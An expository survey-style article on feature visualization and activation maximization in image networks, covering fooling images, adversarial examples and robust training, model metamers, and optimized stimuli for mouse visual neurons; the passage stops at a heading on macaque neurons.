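In a summary of their paper, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore and to generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them. They advise researchers always to combine it with other methods, including photographs from the dataset, but note that someone could manipulate a network to make those photographs misleading too.

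The strongest defence of the method, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), predates this criticism. It studies units that respond to curves and splits the idea of a "curve detector" into separate claims. One is the causal claim that the unit responds to curves themselves and not to something that accompanies them. Feature visualization provides part of the evidence for this, because optimizing an image for the unit produces a curve. Another is that the unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, which the paper tests mainly with synthetic images that vary those properties one at a time.

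The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. The Brendel Group, the laboratory behind the occlusion experiment, wrote that the method undoubtedly has an important place in interpretability. They still disagree about how much a picture of a curve adds to the causal claim. The picture shows that curves can drive the unit, but the separate tests are needed to show that curves are what drives it in general. Curves are also a favourable case because researchers can easily draw them and vary their properties one at a time, which would be much harder with dog fur.

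Researchers still use the method. *SALVE* (2025) applies it, with a smoothness penalty and random transformations, to features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations with features, only a few of which are active at once. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) uses it to visualize tissue and cancer classes in a pathology model. The paper advises readers to treat the images as specific to the model and dataset, not as faithful reconstructions of the model's decision process.

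### Sampling instead of maximizing

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to stop looking for a peak. They start from p(x), the distribution of natural images, and ask how a feature's activation s(x) would reshape it:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

This is the same reweighting that turned class 0 clams into class 1 clams, with β in place of b. The researcher draws several samples from q instead of finding one best image, and each sample should look natural and activate the feature.

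One reason to avoid a peak is that the most probable image under a distribution can be very unlike a typical sample from it. If the brightness of each pixel in television static follows a bell curve centred on mid-grey, the most probable image is plain grey, but static never looks plain grey because some of its many pixels always deviate. Zhou and colleagues show that maximizing the activation minus a penalty, s(x) − λR(x), amounts to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as a hand-designed substitute for the distribution of natural images. The search returns the peak of the resulting distribution, which is atypical in the same way as the plain grey image and has whatever properties the penalty favours, such as excessive smoothness.

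They also criticize collecting every photograph above some activation threshold. High activations are rare, so most of the selected photographs lie just above the threshold, and a small change in the threshold can add or remove many photographs. The reweighted distribution has no threshold and changes gradually as β rises.

To draw the samples, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise from random static in many small steps. At each step, the model predicts the finished image. Their method computes the feature's activation for that prediction and nudges the sample in the direction that would raise the activation. Using features from DINOv3, a large vision model, they compared their method with MACO, an activation maximization method from 2023, and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt whose images activate the feature. They tuned all three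 to reach activations comparable to those of the four most strongly activating photographs in ImageNet.

For each of 100 features, raters then saw four images per method, without knowing which method had produced them, and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept. Four human raters gave the new method an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. Two AI raters, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, also rated it highest. The raters' written descriptions agreed with each other slightly more for the new method than for the others.

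The result shows that the samples are easier to interpret, but not that the interpretations are correct. Unlike Borowski and colleagues' participants, the raters did not have to predict the feature's activation on new images. They also did not score real photographs, which had been the better guide in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. The comparison covers only the activation level of the top four photographs, but people's understanding broke down at activations slightly below the top. A smaller β would generate examples with more moderate activations. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that affect the model. Generating the samples also takes more time and memory than maximizing an activation.

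### The other images that activate a unit

In one test, Zhou and colleagues kept a feature's activation between about 16 and 18 while pushing the generated images to match a fixed caption more and more closely. The content of the images changed greatly, which shows how loosely an activation level constrains an image.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) first used an image generator to search for an image that strongly activates a class unit. They then searched for images as different as possible from the first that kept the unit's activation as close as possible to its original level. Because the method needs no derivatives, it could in principle also work on living neurons.

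For 77 class units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the resulting images were an average pixel distance of 271 from the starting image, further than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other, and the activation fell by 34%. When the same method was run in reverse to find small changes that remove the activation entirely, the average distance was only 72. The unit's response therefore drops steeply in some directions and slowly in others, and the peak image alone does not show which.

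The images varied in different ways depending on where in the network the researchers measured the difference between them. Maximizing the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximizing it in a middle layer produced new textures and colours, while maximizing it in a late layer produced new viewpoints or several copies of the object. A "cup" unit, for example, tolerates all of these changes to some degree, but a single picture of a cup would not show this.

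Tausani and colleagues also asked 25 people to sort images into 12 categories. For the adversarially trained network, people classified the peak images about as accurately as photographs. They did worse on images that differed from their starting image in deeper layers, even though the search was meant to preserve the activation. For a standard network, people found the peak images hard to recognize, and they recognized images that differed in a late layer more easily than those that differed in pixels or in a middle layer. So even if people can recognize a unit's peak image, they may not recognize other images that activate it.

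This map of a unit's responses also depends on the generator's prior. The generator had learned from naturalistic images, and its outputs lacked the fine-grained patterns that usually appear when researchers maximize the units of a standard network. The search could find many different images of cups, but it was unlikely to find a patch of noise that activates the "cup" unit just as well.

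## Fooling images

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that maximize classifiers' confidence, without using a generator trained on photographs. People could make no sense of most of the images they found, although the researchers had hoped for recognizable pictures of each class. The classifiers labelled many of these meaningless images with more than 99% confidence.

### Evolving images for a classifier

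The experiments used two networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet classifies handwritten digits. It was trained on 60,000 small images from MNIST and misclassified fewer than 1% of new digits. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and its top prediction was wrong for 43% of the photographs.

The main search was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no derivatives. It stores the best image so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images at random, changes it randomly, and runs the result through the network. If the new image scores higher for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaces the stored image.

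Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel value starts out random and changes independently, so the results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) computes each pixel's colour from its position. The algorithm changes this network, so one mutation can alter the whole image. A CPPN that passes the horizontal position through a bell curve makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and one that uses a sine wave repeats a pattern. CPPNs can also produce recognizable pictures. Visitors to a website had bred some by repeatedly choosing the images they liked, and AlexNet's label often fitted what the visitors saw in them.

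On LeNet, both encodings produced images that did not look like digits but reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On AlexNet, the CPPN images reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as the 87% for photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. The static images reached a median of only 22% after 20,000 generations, although they passed 99% for 45 classes. Gradient ascent also produced images that were mostly unrecognizable but received 99.99% confidence.

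The low median for static came from a short search. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and got a similar median of 26% with 8,000 tries per class. With 50,000 tries, the median rose to 99.9%.

### Retraining with fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues found that retraining an MNIST network with an added class for fooling images did not stop new images from fooling it. They started with 6,000 CPPN images in this eleventh class. They then evolved new images against the retrained network, added 1,000 of those to the class, and repeated the cycle until they had trained 15 networks. Images evolved against the last network still reached a median confidence of 99%.

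The remedy seemed to work better on ImageNet. After the network was retrained with 9,000 fooling images in an extra class, its median confidence in newly evolved CPPN images fell from 88% to 12%. But it put 45 of 70 recognizable CPPN pictures from the website in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of CPPN images, which differ more from photographs than from handwritten digits.

Gupta and colleagues had less success in the *SPOOF* experiments, where they retrained AlexNet and two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with 10,000 fooling images each. For CPPN images, AlexNet's median confidence fell only from 91% to 84%, and ResNet-50's rose from 52% to 60%. For static, ResNet-50's median fell from 80% to 3%, but the medians of the other two were still above 99%. The comparison with the 2014 result is not quite fair, because Gupta and colleagues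 retrained only the last layer, which left the features that the fooling images activate in earlier layers unchanged.

### Scores where there are no data

During training, a classifier's error is an average over the training images. A patch of static isn't one of those images, so the classifier's output for it doesn't affect the error, whether that output is 1% goldfish or 99%. Training changes the output for static only as a side effect of fitting the weights to photographs. Two networks could therefore give every photograph the same label and still label static differently.

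The leading explanation in Nguyen and colleagues' paper is that classifiers are discriminative models, which estimate p(y|x), the probability of each class y given the image x. These probabilities must add to 1, so an ordinary classifier cannot label an image "none of these". It only has to separate the classes, and the region it classifies as goldfish can be far larger than the part that contains goldfish photographs. An image deep inside that region may get high confidence even though it is far from any photograph, as the clam with the impossibly thick shell did.

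A generative model also estimates p(x), the probability of the image itself. In principle, a system could discount a confident label when p(x) is low. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this, because the generative models of 2014 did not work well on images as varied as ImageNet's.

### Confidence far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying all the values of almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU network's confidence in some class as close to 100% as desired. This result is stronger than the mix of high and low confidence one might expect if training leaves the scores unconstrained.

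The proof relies on these networks being piecewise linear. Each network applies the same linear formula to all inputs that activate the same ReLU units, so it divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the score of class k is

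f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k holds the weights for class k in that region and a_k is a constant. Every score now changes at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate pulls further and further ahead. Suppose there are two classes with rates of 2.0 and 1.9 and equal constants. The softmax gives the first class 52% at α = 1, 73% at α = 10 and 99.3% at α = 50. The argument fails only if the leading classes have exactly equal rates, which Hein and colleagues consider hard to imagine in a normally trained network.

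Radial basis function networks behave differently because each training example's contribution to the scores shrinks as the input gets farther from that example. When the input is far from all the examples, the contributions vanish and every class gets nearly the same probability.

Pixel values have limits, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters with a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8. They then clipped the pixel values back to the legal range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images, so the effect also occurs within the legal range.

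They also tried to prevent it through training. They filled half of each training batch with noise and trained the network to give every class equal probability on it. They chose noise over a generative model because other researchers had found that such models can assign high probability to images of the wrong kind. The training worked for noise, but a search that started from noise still found nearby images on which the network's average confidence was 98.5%. When training included a search for the highest-confidence image near each noise sample, that figure fell to 11%, close to the minimum of 10% for ten classes. Accuracy on real photographs did not suffer.

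The improvement depended on the kind of unfamiliar photograph. Average confidence fell from 80% to 26% on photographs of house numbers, but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a collection similar to CIFAR-10 with different classes. Scaling up noise still produced 99.9% confidence, although the median scaling factor required rose from 8 to 45.

The theorem cannot explain every fooling image. ViT-B/16 is not a ReLU network and has no such linear regions, yet it was the easiest of the three classifiers to fool in most of the *SPOOF* experiments.

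### Fragments of the class and patterns nobody can see

Many CPPN images contain features of their target class. The image for "remote control" has a grid of buttons, and images for the digit 1 tend to have vertical bars. Some images repeat one feature many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often dropped slightly. They concluded that networks tend to learn textures and parts more than the overall structure of an object. A network that required a whole fox would give a lower score to an image with dozens of fox ears.

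Some fooling images work on more than one network. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies gave the same label to 64% of the CPPN images, but both were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6% of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on about a fifth. Networks trained on the same photographs probably share some features that the search can exploit, while the highest scores depend more on the particular network.

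Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can see these features. They showed people 48 of the CPPN images, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another image. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. With all 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants still matched AlexNet more often than chance. People also did better than chance at matching eight images of static to their classes. Zhou and Firestone note that, on very close inspection, such static often has a small object-like shape in it.

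Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement than the 88% suggests. A participant needed only two matches in 48 to count as better than chance. On average, people chose AlexNet's label for about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing. A few images depict their class, such as one of a chain-link fence. Others have features that fit several classes. Agreement was no better than chance on 21 of the 48 images.

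Their own experiments tested how specific the visible features are to a class. One image, which AlexNet labels "volcano", contains a fluorescent orange curve. Participants had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could have such a curve. Across ten images with similarly chosen alternatives, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 50% of the time. So features like the orange curve tell people something about the class, but much less than the network's confidence of over 99% would suggest.

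Dujmović and colleagues also used gradient ascent to make new static-like images, and people could not match any of them to its class better than chance. Even for 20 images on which at least nine out of ten networks agreed, participants given closely matched alternative labels chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance.

A pattern that people cannot recognize may still be a real regularity in photographs. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, masked 95% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs and kept the 5% that mattered most to a network's decision. People could not make out the object, but the network classified the masked photographs as accurately as the full ones. New networks trained only on masked photographs also did well on masked versions of photographs that were not in their training data. The remaining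 pixels therefore carry information about the class. Their positions, as well as their colours, may have revealed the first network's answer, because the selection of pixels depended on that network's decision. The first network classified 95% of its masked photographs correctly, but a second network with the same design, trained on full photographs, classified only 26% of them correctly.

Random noise can also activate features that respond to recognizable things in photographs. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder trained only on the activations that random noise produced in a vision transformer. Among photographs, one of its features responded most to furry dogs and another to food such as cheeseburgers.

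Recognizable features in a fooling image, such as a remote control's buttons or a fence's wire mesh, give a researcher a hypothesis to check on photographs. Static that fools only one network does not, because the image alone doesn't show whether the static combines faint regularities that the network also uses on photographs or exploits scores that training never constrained.

### Image classifiers and vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

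Newer designs can still be fooled. In *SPOOF*, Gupta and colleagues mainly use the same trial-and-error search that later produced the dotted squares, but they start from a black image. After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence was 97% for AlexNet, 98% for ResNet-50 and 99.6% for ViT-B/16, and the search had typically changed less than 4% of the pixels. AlexNet's mean confidence was lower, at 75%, because the search failed on some classes. With three times as many tries, the method also reached median confidences of 97% or more on the versions retrained with fooling images.

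*SPOOK* uses dotted squares to extend this to systems that are not classifiers. OpenCLIP ranked the intended caption first among 1,000 for 94% of the squares. Gupta and colleagues also tested DINOv3, which learns from images without labels or captions. It turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar images. For each class, they averaged the embeddings of 50 photographs and searched for a square whose embedding was close to that average. For 86% of the squares, the intended class's average was the closest of the 1,000. Since DINOv3 learns without labels, learning to tell labelled classes apart cannot be the only cause of fooling images. Squares made for one model worked poorly on the other, so the patterns are largely model-specific.

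Networks that compare images with text can also be fooled by a single image that matches many texts. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) optimized one image to match the titles of ten famous paintings. CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, gave this unrecognizable image a score of about 0.54 for every title, while the paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles. CLIP places images and texts in different parts of its embedding space, so even a well-matched photograph and caption stay some distance apart, but an image unlike any photograph can land closer to the texts. Reducing the separation between images and texts made such fooling images less effective.

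Vision-language models that answer in words are harder to test, because a confident answer about a patch of static may not depend on the static. *Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses the finding that these models give confident and often correct answers to questions about an image even when they receive no image. A fair test therefore needs two controls, one with no image and one with random noise.

In *SKILL.PNG*, Seeth, Kempkes and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons, although they aimed to improve models rather than fool them. They started from a plain grey image and used derivatives to adjust its pixels until a model given the image did better at a task. On a travel-planning test, Gemma-4-E4B, a small open-weight model, scored 25% without an image, 25% with random noise and 62.5% with the optimized image. Written instructions that another language model had refined for the same task raised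 the score only to 41%. On a test of tool use, the method found no image that improved Gemma's score. But the travel-planning result shows that optimized pixels can strongly change what a current model does, in ways that random pixels do not.

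## Image models whose maximizing inputs are recognizable

The searches described so far usually needed an image penalty or a trained generator to produce recognizable pictures. The alternatives are to train the network differently and then run a plain search on it, or to leave the network unchanged and build the image from layers of different resolutions.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers a network's average error, L, on images x with labels y. Adversarial training lowers its error on the worst nearby version of each image:

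min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, δ is a change to the image, and ε is the maximum size of δ, usually too small for people to notice. In a training step on a photograph of a dog, the program first uses derivatives to find a small change that makes the network less likely to label the photograph "dog". It then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered photograph "dog". Faint patterns are of little use under this training because a small δ can erase or reverse them. For the same reason, this procedure reduced the weight on shell thickness in the clam example.

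Researchers call the resulting networks robust. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes the training as a prior on the features a network learns. Feature visualization instead uses priors on the image.

To test this idea, they trained standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 and searched for images that maximized single units in the layer just before the class scores, with no penalty or random transformations. For the standard network, the resulting images often still looked like the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. For the robust network, the images contained recognizable features, such as stripes or red limbs. Each unit produced the same feature whether the search started from noise or an unrelated photograph. The test photographs that activated a unit most strongly also contained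 its feature.

That agreement with photographs is evidence that the maximizing images are faithful, but only for the top of each unit's activation range. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments, photographs were still a better guide to a robust network than the maximizing images were.

Engstrom and colleagues also altered one photograph until its activations in the same layer nearly matched those of a second photograph. With the standard network, a small change was enough, and the altered photograph still looked like the original. With the robust network, a close match required a change much larger than the ε used in training, and the result resembled the second photograph. The resemblance held even for kinds of object that were not in the training data.

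### Class images from a robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used robust networks to generate pictures of whole classes. They changed a starting image, by no more than a set distance, to maximize the classifier's confidence in the chosen class. Most of the results were recognizable, even though the ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate on photographs.

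The researchers drew the starting images from a Gaussian distribution fitted to photographs of the target class. These images already had some of the class's typical colours and layout, which helped the search. Engstrom and colleagues' unit images did not have this advantage.

The images scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one standard measure of image quality and worse on another. Their Inception Score, which is higher when a separate classifier labels images confidently, was 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and should be low, was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are "essentially adversarial examples", which tend to produce confident answers from other classifiers too. The images can therefore be recognizable and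 still exaggerate whatever classifiers respond to.

They also trained some robust classifiers only to tell horses from zebras, and tried to turn horses into zebras by maximizing the zebra score. This did not work well for one type of robust classifier, apparently because it relied on the background instead of the animal. The maximizing input for such a classifier may accurately reflect what it encodes even if the zebra is unconvincing.

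Later work still relies on the difference between standard and robust networks. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier to steer an image generator, on the grounds that following a standard classifier's gradients leads to meaningless changes. But a robust network has different features from a standard one, so its recognizable images do not show what the standard network encodes.

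### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained recognizable images from ordinary CLIP models without retraining them. The search maximizes CLIP's score for a caption, which is the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding and the caption's. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, it builds the image from a sum:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ) )

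Each Pᵣ is an image of r by r pixels, with r running from 1 to 224. The program enlarges them all to 224 by 224 pixels and adds them up. The tanh function keeps the colour values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts every Pᵣ at once.

The formula may explain why this favours broad shapes. Suppose the score would rise if every pixel became redder, with a derivative of 0.001 at each of the 50,176 positions. A direct search with a step size of 0.1 would change each red value by 0.0001. In the sum, the single red value of the 1×1 component affects every position, so its derivative is about 50 and the same step size changes it by 5 (before the tanh). For a fine checkerboard, the derivatives alternate in sign and nearly cancel in the coarse components, so only the finest components change much.

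The sum can still produce any image, including static or scattered dots, because the 224×224 component alone can. Like the rescaled frequencies in feature visualization, it changes the path of the search but not where the maxima are. Other parts of the method change what the search maximizes. At each step, the program makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each by up to 56 pixels in each direction, adds random noise, and averages the scores from three CLIP models. As with the random shifts in feature visualization, fragile patterns raise this average only slightly.

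Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the search. Adjusting pixels directly produced a noise-like pattern. Adding the shifts, the noise and the extra models gave the image some structure, but it was still incoherent. Adding the sum of resolutions as well produced a natural-looking scene. They report that the shifts and noise work together with the sum, and that neither is sufficient alone. Using three models helped only slightly. The comparison shows example images and doesn't measure how often each version succeeds.

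The method has no trained image generator, so the shape of a volcano or a Cambridge street must come largely from CLIP. The researchers also steered the results with extra captions. For many images they subtracted a fraction of the score for "Optical Character Recognition", because words otherwise tended to appear in the picture. Removing the words improves the picture but hides that written words raise CLIP's score.

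Gupta and colleagues' dotted squares scored highly on OpenCLIP, and two of the three models used here are also OpenCLIP models. The same kind of network can give high scores to both meaningless dots and recognizable scenes, so a network that produces a noise-like result may still have learned something recognizable. Some CLIP models worked particularly badly with this method for no obvious reason, and Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the sum of resolutions avoids noise.

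### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The noise might also be meaningful. Ilyas and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks learn to use faint patterns in photographs that predict the class but that people don't notice.

Their definition covers tasks with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted so that its average is 0. It is useful if E[y · f(x)] is clearly above 0, so it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robust if E[y · f(x)] stays above 0 even after an adversary makes the small change to each image that lowers y · f(x) the most. A useful, non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary photographs, but a small change to the image can make it indicate the wrong class.

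To test whether networks can learn from such features alone, the researchers slightly altered photographs from CIFAR-10 so that a standard network misclassified them, then relabeled each photograph with the wrong class. For example, they altered every dog so that the network classified it as a frog, and labeled it "frog", though people still saw a dog. A new network trained only on these images classified 43.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Visible features can't explain this, because a network that learned them would classify dogs as frogs. When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, accuracy was 63.3%.

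Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. On this view, visualization priors hide some of what the network uses, and a maximizing input that looks like noise may be faithful to the network.

The experiment only partly supports this, because its changes to photographs were small, and a search that starts from noise can change an image much more. A noisy image could contain real regularities and still misrepresent how much each one matters.

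### What the new network learned from

Several researchers proposed other explanations for the relabelling result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the small changes also carried faint traces of visible features. A linear classifier limited to ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the randomly labelled images, so these traces explain part of that result. With the images in which every dog was relabelled "frog", it reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing. Goh therefore found the original conclusion plausible for that version of the experiment.

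In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that the altered pixels are unnecessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training photographs, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled photographs reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. The first network's mistakes contain some information about how it classifies images, which the new network can learn. Researchers call this distillation.

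Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that features pass from one network to the other, but argue that the new network could not do well on real photographs unless those features were useful there. An experiment in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), in which copying failed, supports their reply. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network but left ten others with the correct answer. These changes fooled a newly trained network in the intended way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial changes. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these changes, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for ordinary adversarial changes in the same setup.

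So some adversarial examples exploit features of photographs, while others exploit quirks of one network. The original researchers agree, and say they never meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. Nakkiran also showed that such quirks can arise from overfitting. In a simple task, distinguishing nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, a classifier could in principle withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. But a network that had memorized some wrong labels misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

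The size of the change affects how common each kind is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested whether changes that fooled one network also affected four others with the same design but different random starting weights. About 40% of the successful changes had little effect on the other networks when each colour value could change by up to 3/255, compared with 0.2% when the limit was 8/255. Larger changes therefore mostly used patterns that all five networks had learned.

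A researcher could apply the same test to a maximizing input by showing it to separately trained copies of the network. The result for 8/255 may not hold for images far from any photograph, because Nguyen and colleagues found that their two copies of AlexNet were rarely both highly confident about the same fooling image.

### Are the hidden patterns real features?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a useful feature should help with more than one kind of training. They made one set of images that contained mainly non-robust features and another that contained mainly robust ones. They trained networks on each set using ordinary training with labels and three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations to measure what it had learned. The worst of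 the four methods kept only 31% of its accuracy with natural CIFAR-10 images when trained on non-robust features, while the worst method for robust features kept 79%.

Li and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts that work for one kind of training. This weakens the claim that such patterns are informative about the objects in photographs. But a network trained with labels may still use them, so a maximizing input that contains them could accurately show what that network encodes.

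*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, some of the patterns that look like noise might consist of fragments that people would recognize if they saw them in their usual place.

The definition of a non-robust feature also covers mixtures. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) combines a visible, predictive feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture counts as useful because it still predicts the class, but small changes to the useless part can reverse its prediction. A search that maximizes the mixture could mostly change the useless part and produce a misleading image. Such mixtures cannot explain the relabelling result, because the changes would have altered only the useless part and the new network would have learned to associate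 the visible part with the wrong class.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap and a change in one can affect others. In small artificial models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness. Adversarial training changed superposition both in those models and in ResNet18, a real image network. If overlap is the main cause, a strange image might raise a class's score through interference from features that have little to do with that class.

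### Metamers

A maximizing input might look strange because its score is extreme. Metamers provide a way to check this. In the study of human perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for neural networks. They recorded the activations that a natural image produced at one stage of a network, then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations there nearly matched. They accepted an image only if the match was far better than chance and the network classified it the same way as the original.

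A metamer's activations are as ordinary as those of a natural image at the matched stage and every later stage, so people should recognize metamers easily if extreme activations are the only reason for strange images. Participants sorted metamers into 16 categories, such as types of animal or object. For all ten standard image networks in the main experiments, they recognized metamers from early stages but did little better than chance on those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. The same happened with networks trained without labels. Late-stage metamers from networks trained to recognize speech sounded like noise.

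Extreme activations are therefore not the only cause of strange-looking images. A network discards information at each stage, so many different images can produce the same activations at a late stage. The search for a metamer starts from noise, and noise that the network ignores can remain in the result. Some of the strangeness of a maximizing input may likewise come from details that don't affect its score. However, metamers are not ordinary inputs either, since they are also produced by a search and their activations at earlier stages generally differ from those of the natural image.

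Much of what each network ignored was specific to that network. Other networks usually failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, and people did best on the metamers that other networks also recognized. Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable to both people and other networks, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Adding a smoothness penalty when generating metamers from a standard AlexNet also made them easier for people to recognize, but less so than adversarial training did. Even with adversarial training, late-stage metamers were harder to recognize than natural images.

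Robustness does not seem to account for the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a network resisted adversarial changes and how well people recognized its metamers. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One blurred its internal signals before reducing their resolution, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex and added noise to their responses during training. People recognized metamers from the blurring version much more often, mainly at intermediate stages.

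## Neurons in animal brains

When a search finds a strange image that strongly activates a unit in an artificial network, we know the unit responds to it because the network computed the activation. A search on a model of an animal's neuron is less reliable, because the model may wrongly predict a strong response. Researchers can test the prediction by showing the image to the animal and measuring the real neuron's response.

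### The closed loop in mice

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, tested maximizing images on neurons in five mice. On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,100 grey photographs for half a second each and recorded over 2,000 neurons per mouse in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of visual processing. Overnight, they trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. On photographs outside its training set, the network reached 78% of the accuracy that the neurons' own variability allows. The researchers then froze the network and ran gradient ascent from random noise to find the image with the highest predicted response for each of 150 neurons per mouse. Over the following days, they showed these images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons.

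As a mild prior, the search averaged the derivatives from four separately trained networks and blurred the image after each step, because fine noise otherwise obscured the useful changes.

The optimized images had sharp corners, checkerboards, speckled textures and curved strokes, unlike the Gabor patterns that V1 neurons are usually thought to prefer. A Gabor pattern is a small patch of parallel stripes that fades towards its edges. In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more to their optimized image than to their best Gabor pattern. The researchers also searched 5,000 new photographs for each neuron's most exciting patch, matched in size, position and contrast to the optimized image. Of the 150 neurons, 114 responded more to the optimized image than to this patch, and the difference was statistically significant for 52 of them. Another 11 neurons responded significantly more to the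 patch.

The best patches closely resembled the optimized images, so the features in these images do occur in natural scenes, even though the standard account didn't predict them. But the model predicted that only 1.6% of the photographs would produce more than half the response of the optimized image.

The images probably exaggerate how far V1 as a whole departs from Gabor patterns, because the researchers favoured neurons that the network predicted much better than a linear model did. The image that excites a neuron most is also not necessarily the best guide to its weaker responses. Most neurons responded more strongly to their optimized image than to their best linear filter shown as an image, but that filter predicted their responses better than the optimized image did when it was used as a linear filter.

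Different random starts produced nearly the same image, which Walker and colleagues took as a sign that these neurons tolerate few obvious changes to it. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) used the same loop to search for changes that neurons do tolerate. It reports that varied images can excite the same neuron, while control images equally close to the optimized one excite it much less. Agreement between random starts therefore doesn't prove that only one kind of image excites a neuron.

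### Macaque neurons

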